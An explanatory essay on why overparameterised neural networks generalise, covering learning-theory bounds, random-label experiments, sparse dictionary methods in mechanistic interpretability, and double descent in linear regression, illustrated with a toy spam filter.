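# Why neural networks generalise, and whether the explanation could make them interpretable by design

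## The generalisation puzzle and the meaning of interpretable by design

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by fitting them to examples. Neural networks can recognise images, write text and predict the shapes of proteins. Two facts about them still lack a settled explanation. A large network usually has enough weights to memorise all its training data, yet it tends to perform well on new data, which researchers call generalisation. And people can seldom tell from the weights how a network reaches its outputs. Some researchers suspect that the two problems are related, and that explaining why networks generalise would show how to train networks with parts that people can understand.

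### Many weight settings, one set of data

A small, invented spam filter illustrates both problems. It receives three facts about an email, each a 1 or a 0: whether it contains a link ($x_1$), mentions a prize ($x_2$) and comes from an unknown sender ($x_3$). Two intermediate units, called neurons, each compute a weighted sum of these facts and output that sum, or zero if it is negative. The filter then subtracts a threshold from a weighted sum of the two outputs, $h_1$ and $h_2$, and labels the email spam if the result is positive. The filter has nine weights, counting the threshold.

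Training starts from random weights and a training loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by small repeated steps. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, give the standard rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of all weights, $\nabla L$ gives how fast the loss rises as each weight increases, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the step size. In practice each step uses only a small batch of the examples, and the method is then called stochastic gradient descent.

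Suppose the training data hold four kinds of message. Those with none of the three properties, or with only an unknown sender, are legitimate. Those with both a link and a prize are spam, whether or not the sender is unknown. Links and prizes therefore always appear together in these data. With weights that make $h_1 = x_2$ and ignore the second neuron, and a threshold of ½, the filter detects prizes and makes no mistakes on the training data. A link detector, with $h_1 = x_1$, also makes no mistakes and has exactly the same training loss. But if spam is in fact the mail that mentions a prize, the link detector mislabels all four kinds of message missing from the training data. If all eight kinds are equally common, its training error is zero and its test error, the error rate on fresh data, is 50%. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap.

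Both detectors interpolate, meaning that they fit every training example exactly, so the training loss does not favour either one. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rather than the other. It can come from the architecture, from an explicit penalty on some weight settings, or from the training algorithm. The larger the network, the more choices depend on this bias. An overparameterised network has more weights than it needs to fit the data exactly, and typically infinitely many settings of those weights give an exact fit.

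### The classical guarantee

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when learning from examples works, deals with this by limiting in advance which functions a learner may choose. These functions form the learner's model class, and the capacity of the class is, roughly, how well it can fit arbitrary labels.

If a function is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training error is an average over random draws. It is close to the true error, the chance of a mistake on a new draw, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand voters is close to the result for the whole electorate. But a learner picks its function after seeing the data, so this argument can fail. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives an example in which the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, with one label below 0.5 and another from 0.5 upwards. A classifier stores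 the training examples, repeats the stored label for any input it has seen, and gives every other input the upper label. Its training error is zero, but its true error is one half, no better than guessing.

The repair is to demand that training error be close to true error for every function in the class at once. Then it does not matter which one the learner picks. For a finite class $H$ and $m$ examples drawn independently from one source, a result that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) prove in *Understanding Machine Learning* amounts to this: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every function $h$ in $H$ satisfies

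$$|L_S(h) - L_D(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|H|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

where $L_S$ is the training error, $L_D$ the true error and $|H|$ the number of functions in the class. The proof takes two steps. The chance that one function's training error misleads by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Adding up that chance over all the functions multiplies it by $|H|$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the square root. If the spam filter had to choose among three rules, one for each fact, then 1,000 training messages would keep the gap under five percentage points with 95% confidence. For infinite classes a different measure of capacity, the VC dimension, takes over the role of $\log|H|$. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

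The guarantee depends on how tightly the class of functions is restricted. If the class contains a function to match any labels on the training inputs, zero training error was possible whatever the labels were, so achieving it is no evidence that the function will work on new inputs. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David put it, "If someone can explain every phenomenon, his explanations are worthless". Ordinary networks meet this condition at modest sizes. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a network with one layer of neurons and $2n+d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For the spam filter's eight kinds of message, 19 weights are enough to reproduce any of the 256 possible labellings.

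A defender of the classical account could reply that gradient descent might reach only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions a network can represent. The network's effective capacity would then be low, and the classical guarantee would still apply.

### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested that reply by training standard image classifiers twice, once on the true data and once on a copy in which every label was random. A picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane" throughout training. They used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in a thousand classes. The CIFAR10 networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights. The accuracies below, in per cent, come from runs without explicit regularisation, meaning penalties and other techniques that discourage complicated solutions.

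| Data and network | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small Inception | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| CIFAR10, Alexnet | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| CIFAR10, three hidden layers | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| CIFAR10, one hidden layer | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| ImageNet, Inception V3 | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

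Inception and Alexnet are convolutional networks, which process images by applying the same small filters across the whole picture. With random labels, all five networks did about as well as chance on the test images, because the labels are unrelated to the images. Surprisingly, the networks still memorised these labels almost perfectly (fourth column), with the same settings of the training algorithm, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. They also fitted images made of pure noise. When the experimenters corrupted a fraction of the CIFAR10 labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the fraction, so the networks learned from the remaining signal while memorising the corrupted labels.

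Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* that a measure of generalisation cannot be a good one if it comes out the same on the true and the random data. When random labels replaced the true ones, the small Inception network's generalisation gap rose from 14 points to 90, while the architecture, number of weights, images and optimiser stayed the same. None of these can explain the increase unless the labels are also taken into account.

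Three explanations fail, the first being that the networks have low capacity, either overall or when counting only the functions that training can reach. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain why in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, the guarantee would force a small gap between training error and true error on the random labels too. Since true error there has to be near chance, training error would have to be high, but it was near zero. The formula above is also uninformative for a network of this size. Counting 64 bits for each of the small Inception network's 1,649,402 weights, it limits the gap to about 27, although the gap between two error rates can never exceed 1.

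Uniform stability also fails to explain generalisation. It measures how much a learning algorithm's result can change when one training example is replaced, and it ignores the labels, so its value is the same for true and random labels. Explicit regularisation is not the main reason for generalisation either. The small Inception network scored 89.05% on the CIFAR10 test images with random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and 85.75% without either. On ImageNet, removing regularisation lowered accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing. Regularisers also did not reliably prevent memorisation. Inception V3 reached 91.18% accuracy on random ImageNet labels with two regularisers switched on, although Alexnet with weight decay failed to fit the random CIFAR10 labels.

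The experiment does not contradict the theorems, because large networks do not meet their conditions and a learner can do well without a guarantee. Nor does it rule out explanations that depend on the labels or on the particular network that training produced, including guarantees for single trained models. It does weaken the old rule of thumb that a perfect fit is a warning sign. That rule is also hard to reconcile with double descent, in which test error falls a second time as networks grow past the point of exact fit.

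### Why every explanation needs a bias and a match

No learner does well on all conceivable data, and the spam filter is an example. Its training data leave four kinds of message unlabelled, so 16 possible labellings agree with the data. Each of the four kinds is spam in eight of these labellings and legitimate in the other eight, so whichever answer the filter gives is right in exactly half of them. Averaged over all 16, every learner does as well as a coin toss on the unseen messages, whatever its training algorithm.

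The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a version for algorithms that learn to sort inputs into two classes from a training set smaller than half the possible inputs. For any such algorithm, there is a source of data on which some function makes no errors, but the algorithm has at least a 1/7 probability of ending with an error of at least 1/8. Their proof pairs possible truths that differ on one unseen input, as above. A different learner that happened to favour the right function from the start would succeed on the same data.

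Real data come from one true rule, not from an average over all possible rules, so a learner whose bias suits that rule can generalise. An explanation of generalisation therefore has to name both the bias and the property of the data that it matches. For example, a preference for the prize detector helps only where mentions of prizes distinguish spam from other email.

The classical theory depends less on assumptions about the data than its successors do. Its limit on the gap between training and test error holds whatever the source of the data, and only the hope that the class contains a good function rests on knowledge of the subject. On most newer accounts, the network can represent almost anything, and training selects a simple function from those that fit, where "simple" may mean small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that they know of no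 theorem linking such properties of a single function to low error in the way that capacity does for a class. Until someone supplies one, the claim that simple functions are the right ones is an assumption about the data. They consider a few ways to defend it, but endorse none: perhaps the world is simple, or people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them, or the assumption holds only in some subjects. Their objection does not show that a simplicity bias is the wrong explanation, but it does show that the explanation usually lacks a reason to expect simple functions to suit the data.

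### Reading a network, and training one to be readable

Zhang and colleagues expected that a satisfying answer to the puzzle would also make networks more interpretable. Mechanistic interpretability is the field most concerned with this. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the study of the mechanisms underlying generalisation. The paper's practical standard for understanding is that knowledge of the mechanism should let a person predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or do something else useful, such as control the network.

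The field's basic unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "mentions a prize". A feature may correspond to one neuron, but researchers more often look for it in a fixed weighted combination of several neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights connecting them that together carry out an identifiable part of the computation. The prize detector's circuit is trivial, running from the prize input through the first neuron to the output.

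Now give the same filter a different set of weights:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + 2x_3, \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The score is $x_2 - \tfrac12$, so this filter gives the same answer as the prize detector on all eight kinds of message. But a single neuron can mix several facts. When $h_1$ equals 2, the message may have an unknown sender and nothing else, or it may have a link and a prize. The two neurons together still hold all three facts, since we can tell from $h_2$ alone whether there is a link and whether the sender is unknown, and from $h_1 - h_2$ whether there is a prize. This is superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, so that single neurons mix several meanings. Mixed neurons are common in practice. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers who studied image networks one neuron at a time kept finding neurons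 that responded to several unrelated things, and that attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, have the same problem.

Decomposition means splitting a network into parts that a person can understand individually and that together account for its behaviour. Splitting the mixed filter into its two neurons fails. Splitting it into the combinations $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2$ works much better, because the first has a single meaning and the second has only two. Sharkey and colleagues treat decomposition as the first step in explaining a finished network, followed by describing what each part does and testing that description. They judge that current methods lack solid theoretical foundations.

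The alternative is to train a network to be interpretable by design, so that people can understand its parts without decomposing it afterwards. The idea is older than large networks. Sharkey and colleagues trace it to small models such as decision trees and linear models, and it continues in designs such as concept-bottleneck models, which must first express an input in terms of concepts that people have named and then produce an output. A designer could apply the idea to the spam filter by allowing each neuron to draw on only one fact. This would rule out the mixed weights, but the two neurons could then hold only two of the three facts.

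That constraint does not help a designer choose between the prize detector and the link detector. The link detector is perfectly readable but fails on new mail, and the mixed filter is hard to read even though it generalises perfectly. A theory of generalisation based only on a network's outputs cannot be used to distinguish the mixed filter from the prize detector, so it would also have to cover the weights or the neurons before it could help a designer. Readability still has its own value, because anyone who reads the link detector can see that it ignores prizes, which they could not learn from its training error.

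The constraint was also easy to write because the designer knew the relevant facts beforehand, but usually nobody does. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock face). People might do such sums by simple carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect. A designer who had built carrying into the architecture to make it readable would probably have ruled that method out.

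## The argument that readable networks need a theory of generalisation

Sharkey and colleagues suggest how a designer might make a network readable without knowing in advance how it will solve its task: find out which parts of a network are responsible for its generalisation, then train networks in which those parts are separate from the start. The review by Sharkey and colleagues combines the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations, not all of whom need agree with every part of it. Set out as premises, the argument is:

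1. Current methods do not split networks reliably, and nobody has a sound definition of a correct split.
2. The aim of splitting a network is to explain how it generalises, so the right parts are the ones that produce its generalisation.
3. A theory of generalisation would identify those parts.
4. Existing theories have not yet yielded objects that interpretability researchers can use.
5. Once researchers know what the parts are, they may be able to train networks that come "pre-carved", meaning already divided into them.

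Sharkey and colleagues conclude only that such a theory may be important. It does not follow that nobody will train readable networks without one, because some other method might identify the parts first. A single network would refute that stronger claim if people had trained it to be readable without any theory of generalisation, it was about as capable as ordinary networks, and its parts accounted for its behaviour on new inputs. (Without the condition on capability, a decision tree would do.) The weaker claim is harder to refute because of the word "may", but it would look wrong if a successful theory of generalisation left the parts undetermined, or if the parts it identified were no more useful than those found by trial and error.

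### How sparse dictionary learning works

Most of the evidence that current methods are unreliable concerns sparse dictionary learning, the most popular way to split a network. It starts from activations, the numbers that a layer's neurons output for a given input, and describes them as a sum of a few features from a long list. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

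$$x \approx \hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, each $d_j$ is a direction (a fixed pattern across the neurons), and $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$, which is zero for most inputs. The list can hold many more features than the layer has neurons, as superposition requires. A small network called a sparse autoencoder learns the directions and strengths by minimising

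$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at which inputs activate it.

The mixed spam filter from the previous section shows how this can mislead. On its training data, the two neurons output (2, 1) for a message with a link and a prize, (2, 2) for an unknown sender alone, and (4, 3) for all three. A dictionary with the directions (2, 1) and (2, 2) reproduces these outputs exactly, and its two features can be named "link and prize" and "unknown sender". The sparsity penalty favours it over a dictionary with a separate direction for prizes, which would need two features to describe a message with a link and a prize. But a new message that mentions only a prize produces (1, 0), which no combination of the two features with positive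 strengths can reproduce. The dictionary is sparse, readable and exact on the training data, but it fails on the kind of message that an explanation of generalisation has to cover.

Fitting the dictionary to all eight kinds of message would avoid this error, so the solution here is better data, not better theory. The choice of data also matters for language models. Sharkey and colleagues report that dictionaries trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while dictionaries trained on chats had one.

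### How badly it works on real networks

Researchers measure what a dictionary misses by replacing a network's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and seeing how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which the large language model GPT-4, using reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing power. In the much smaller GPT-2, performance fell by 10% with dictionaries trained on data for the task, and by 40% with dictionaries trained on the full range of text. Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but in the limit they assign one feature to each data point, which explains nothing. The size and direction of the errors are largely predictable from the original activations, so the method seems to miss some structure systematically.

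A newer version, the cross-layer transcoder, lets each feature contribute to several later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of these features on an 18-layer language model. They replaced all the layers that process each position in the text separately, and the altered model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half the prompts.

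The features also change from run to run. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of dictionary on the same data from different random starting points, often fewer than half the features recur. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a figure of about 30%. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and that the unstable ones together span much the same region of activation space each time. Dictionaries from different runs may therefore locate the information consistently but divide it into different features, which is still a problem because the purpose of decomposition is to divide it.

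Korznikov and colleagues tested dictionaries on artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers, and about 20 of the 3,200 features were active at a time. They gave each dictionary the correct size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four leading designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

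They then compared fully trained dictionaries with partly random ones on real language models. In one partly random version, the directions could not move far from their random starting values. These dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 at making targeted edits. The restricted directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, a good score on these tests is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own features.

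These results support the premise that current methods are unreliable, but they are mixed on whether a theory is the remedy. The artificial test exposed an engineering problem, because the definition of a feature was never in doubt. Three designs still failed, and a stricter limit on the number of active features made the fourth work when features were equally common. In a real network, nobody has the list of true features, so nobody can tell which of two good reconstructions is right, and better engineering alone will not settle that. Sharkey and colleagues raise another conceptual problem, which is that dictionaries describe activations, whereas the weights and the operations applied to them perform the computation.

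### Why generalisation might identify the parts

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) defends the connection between parts and generalisation most directly. The paper argues that patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how the network behaves on new inputs. Two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and therefore generalise differently, as the link detector and the prize detector do. Tests on more data of the same kind will not tell them apart, so the paper concludes that researchers must study the structure itself.

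The reverse inference fails because different parts can produce the same generalisation, as the mixed filter and the prize detector show. Even a complete account of how a network generalises might therefore leave several ways to split it into parts. The premise that the right parts are "the ones that produce generalisation" needs a further rule for choosing among them.

One possible rule is simplicity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. It concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of following gradient descent to one. For $n$ training examples, the probability of the region around a solution $w$ is higher when the following quantity is lower, leaving out smaller terms:

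$$n\,\ell(w) + \lambda(w)\log n$$

Here $\ell(w)$ is the average loss and $\lambda(w)$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity that is lower for simpler solutions. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the more accurate solution eventually becomes more probable, but a simpler one can be more probable at first. For example, if a simple solution has a loss 0.01 higher than a complex one and a coefficient 5 lower, the simple solution is more probable until there are about 4,200 examples. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that an AI system could in this way acquire a simplified version of what its designers wanted, even from flawless training data. Gradient descent need not behave like Bayesian learning, but they cite an experiment in which small networks similar to language models first approached a simpler solution that generalised and later settled on a more complex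 one that memorised.

The local learning coefficient depends on a network's weights and not only on its outputs, so it could in principle distinguish two networks that behave identically. But it is a single number for a whole solution, which is much less information than a list of the network's parts would require.

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) propose a broader programme they call learning mechanics. It would study training as physicists study motion, using simple solvable cases, useful limits and laws for average quantities. They hope it will support interpretability by testing four assumptions researchers usually take for granted. Linearity means features correspond to directions in the activations. Locality means a feature or circuit occupies a particular subset of the network's components. Sparsity means each feature or circuit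 is active or relevant on only a small fraction of inputs. Compositionality means complex computations are built from simpler, modular ones.

The mixed filter breaks some of these. Its prize feature, the difference between the two neurons, is linear but not local. Links and unknown senders share a single direction and differ only in strength, so no linear reading separates them. Sharkey and colleagues report that not all features are linear in some real networks, and that pushing hard for sparsity can produce splits that are harder to interpret. A theory could help researchers predict such failures instead of discovering them one model at a time.

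Simon and colleagues also ask whether training minimises some measure of complexity and, if so, whether sparse features and circuits emerge as the solution. If they do, a single bias towards low complexity would explain both why a network generalises and why it has the parts it has, which is what the argument most needs. They list this as an open question and expect a theoretical answer within a decade.

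### Objections

Engineers often build things before anyone can explain them. Simon and colleagues note that steam engines came before thermodynamics, and that trial and error in building aeroplanes helped to motivate aerodynamic theory. Readable networks could arrive the same way. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that tinkering was enough only until engineers pushed steam engines to extreme pressures and temperatures. Fatal accidents then led to government investigations, and safety came to depend on a deeper theory. That is a good reason to want a theory before relying on powerful AI systems in unfamiliar conditions, but it doesn't show that the first readable networks must wait for one. Barez and colleagues, for example, describe fine-tuning a language model together with its dictionary while keeping the dictionary's directions perpendicular, which makes the features reliably recoverable.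 This method comes from the mathematics of dictionaries rather than from a theory of generalisation.

Other foundations have been proposed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that researchers use "feature" for neurons, directions, dictionary entries and pieces of circuits, and proposes causal analysis as a foundation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define when two networks share an interpretation without first having to specify that interpretation. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, call for explicit rules for inferring mechanisms from observations, and *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) draws on statistical physics. Any of these might provide the missing definition of a part before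 anyone has explained generalisation, which counts against the strong claim but not the weak one.

A theory of generalisation might also be too coarse to identify a network's parts. Reviewing Simon and colleagues' paper in *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC (2026) argued that learning mechanics offers no hope of recovering the algorithm that any particular network has learned. He added that learning mechanics has had few practical uses, while simple toy models of superposition led to dictionary methods that at least one leading AI company uses. Days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he gave more credit to work on very wide networks, which has produced confirmed predictions about how to set learning rates. He still considered a theory of which features networks learn "far from established".

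Simon and colleagues concede much of this. They expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions of meaning by itself, and they compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. Physics helps biologists, so the comparison is consistent with the weak claim. But nobody derives an animal's organs from mechanics, and if the analogy holds, a theory of generalisation would constrain the search for a network's parts without identifying them.

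Perhaps the missing theory is a theory of data. A commenter on LawrenceC's review argued that sophisticated theories of learning have had so little to say about the best language models because most of the relevant complexity lies in the text the models learn from. Some evidence supports this. Simon and colleagues report that image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and that the internal representations of different networks grow more alike as performance improves, although how alike depends on the measure of similarity. If networks trained on the same data always ended up with the same parts, a theory of data would be most of what we need to predict those parts. LawrenceC answers that generalisation also depends on the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any data. Simon and colleagues say that we need theories of both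 learning and data, which is surely right for generalisation, because it requires a bias and data that match. Researchers could investigate how much the data and the learner each contribute to the parts inside a network by holding the data fixed and varying the architecture and the training method.

### Three tests for a theory

To support the argument, a theory must first define a network's parts precisely enough that two researchers who apply the definition to the same network get the same answer. Predicting test error is not enough. For the mixed filter, the definition should determine whether the difference between the two neurons counts as a part, and whether it is the same part as the prize detector's single neuron. Where several ways of dividing a network into parts are equally good, the theory should show that they are and explain why.

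The theory must also predict a network's parts before training, from the data, the architecture and the training method. Such a theory would have predicted the Fourier method in the network that learned modular addition. Since training starts from random weights, the prediction might be a set of probabilities. It should do better than a simple baseline, such as the partly random dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues used.

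Finally, the theory must give designers a way to influence the parts, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe as learning to write structure as well as read it. Following the theory should produce the predicted change inside the network, not just a better score. Designers wouldn't need a theory to push the spam filter from detecting links to detecting prizes, because they could add messages that mention a prize but contain no link. Getting the prize detector instead of the mixed filter is harder, because no extra labelled examples can rule out either one. The theory would have to show how the architecture or the training method determines which one the network learns.

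## Double descent and harmless overfitting

Much of the recent work on how networks can memorise wrong labels and still do well on new data grew out of a curve.

Textbooks present test error as a trade-off between bias and variance. A model with too few weights cannot express the pattern in the data, and the resulting error is called bias. A model with too many weights fits chance features of its training set, so its predictions would change considerably if it were trained on a different one. This sensitivity is called variance. As models grow, bias falls and variance rises, so test error follows a U-shaped curve. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) extended the curve past the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model first fits every training example exactly. Test error peaked at the threshold and then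 fell again, usually below the lowest point of the U.

Their clearest experiment used a network with one layer of neurons whose incoming weights were random and fixed, so training changed only the output weights. When they trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, test error peaked at 10,000 neurons, where the classifier had no predictive ability. Much larger networks beat the best small one, and the mathematical limit of infinitely many neurons performed best. When they trained all the weights of an ordinary network on 4,000 digits, the threshold came near 40,000 weights, or about 50 neurons. Random forests, which average many decision trees, produced a similar curve, so the cause cannot be specific to neural networks.

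Belkin and colleagues propose an explanation based on the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Beyond the threshold, many weight settings fit the data exactly, and their procedure for the fixed-neuron networks picks the one with the smallest norm. A larger network has more exact fits, so the smallest norm goes down. In a demonstration with ten data points, a fit with 40 random neurons had a norm of about 695 and a jagged curve, while a fit with 4,000 had a norm of about 159 and a much smoother curve. The preference for small norms is the inductive bias, which has to match the smoothness of the true pattern in the data.

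### Model size, training time and amount of data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) found similar peaks when they trained one network for longer or gave it more data. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches nearly zero training error. Longer training raises this number and wrong labels lower it. They hypothesise that any change that raises this complexity lowers test error when the complexity is well below or well above the number of training examples, but can increase test error when the two are about equal.

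They tested this on image classifiers and translation models, and in some runs they replaced a fraction of the training labels with random wrong ones. ResNet18 is a standard image network with 18 layers, and the convolutional network below has five layers and was trained with stochastic gradient descent.

| Data and network | Wrong labels added | Peak as the model grows | Peak as training continues |
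|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | none | no, a plateau | no |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 10%, 15% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | none | no | no |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | none | yes | no |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | yes | yes |
| German–English translation, transformer | none | yes | no |

Wrong labels made the peak higher and moved it towards larger models. This fits the hypothesis, because a network needs more capacity to memorise wrong labels. It is less clear whether clean data can produce a peak. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) also reports a peak on CIFAR-100 without added noise and concludes that artificial corruption is not the cause. But CIFAR-100 already contains many more mistaken or ambiguous labels than CIFAR-10, as *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) points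 out. Nakkiran and colleagues think that label noise is a proxy for anything in the data that the model cannot capture.

More data can also make a model worse. In the translation experiments, some models did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000. Extra samples generally lower test error, but they also move the threshold towards larger models, so a model that was beyond it can end up at it.

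Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) examined the effect of training time in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, giving 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. For about 100 passes through the data, a seven-layer network learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to memorise the wrong labels, and its test loss rose until about pass 7,000 before falling again, even as the network went on fitting the wrong labels. Networks with three and five layers memorised the wrong labels just as thoroughly but showed no second descent, so something besides fitting the training data exactly must have helped the larger network.

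Effective model complexity predicts the peak better than the number of weights does. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion weights, one for each combination of example and class. Inception V3 has fewer than 30 million, yet it memorised nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' random ImageNet labels. But a network's effective complexity can only be found by training it, and Nakkiran and colleagues admit that they have no principled definition of "nearly zero" error or of "well above". Their hypothesis roughly predicts where the peak will be but doesn't explain why error falls beyond it.

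### The peak in linear regression

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate the whole curve. Suppose each example has $p$ uncorrelated Gaussian features with variance 1, and its target is $y = x\cdot\beta + \varepsilon$, where $\beta$ contains the true weights and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The squared length of $\beta$ is $r^2$ (the signal). We fit weights $\hat\beta$ to $n$ examples, which form the rows of a matrix $X$, by minimising squared training error. If several settings tie, we take the one with the smallest norm, which is also the one gradient descent reaches when started from zero. Excluding the noise in the new target, the test error is the squared distance between $\hat\beta$ and $\beta$.

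With fewer features than examples, the solution is unique and misses the true weights by

$$\hat\beta - \beta = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top \varepsilon$$

All the error therefore comes from noise. Its average is $\sigma^2$ times the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $(X^\top X)^{-1}$. For Gaussian features, that trace averages $p/(n-p-1)$. With $g = p/n$, this is close to $g/(1-g)$ in large problems.

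With more features than examples, the minimum-norm solution is

$$\hat\beta = \Pi\beta + X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1}\varepsilon$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the part of $\beta$ that lies in the $n$-dimensional space spanned by the training inputs. The data contain no information about the rest, and the learner sets it to zero. Since the features favour no direction, this space holds on average a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$, and the learner misses $r^2(1-1/g)$. The noise now contributes $\sigma^2$ times the trace of $(XX^\top)^{-1}$, which averages $n/(p-n-1)$, or about $1/(g-1)$. Putting the two cases together gives

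$$R(g) = \begin{cases} \sigma^2\,\dfrac{g}{1-g} & g<1\\[2ex] r^2\left(1-\dfrac1g\right)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & g>1\end{cases}$$

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues prove in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) that the same formula holds for many kinds of non-Gaussian features in the limit of large problems.

A single training example shows why the error becomes so large at $g=1$. With one feature, the learner sets the weight to $y/x$, so the noise shifts it by $\varepsilon/x$, which is huge if $x$ is close to zero. With 100 features, the noise shifts the list of weights by a distance of $\varepsilon$ divided by the length of $x$, and that length is nearly always close to 10. Similarly, in larger problems where $p$ and $n$ are almost equal, the training inputs usually barely vary in some direction, and the learner needs huge weights to fit the noise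 along it. With more features, the learner can fit the noise with smaller weights.

The table gives the error for a signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. Its last column is for ridge regression, which adds a penalty $\lambda\lVert\hat\beta\rVert^2$ to the squared training error. The errors in that column are for the best choice of $\lambda$.

| $g = p/n$ | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Total | Total with tuned ridge penalty |
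|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Here the second descent does not reach as low an error as the first. Beyond the threshold, the error is lowest at $g=2$, where it is three times the error at $g=0.5$. It then climbs towards 1, the error from always predicting zero. The table also shows that more data can hurt. With 500 features, the learner's error rises from 0.75 after 250 examples to about 2.6 after 455, then falls to 0.25 after 1,000.

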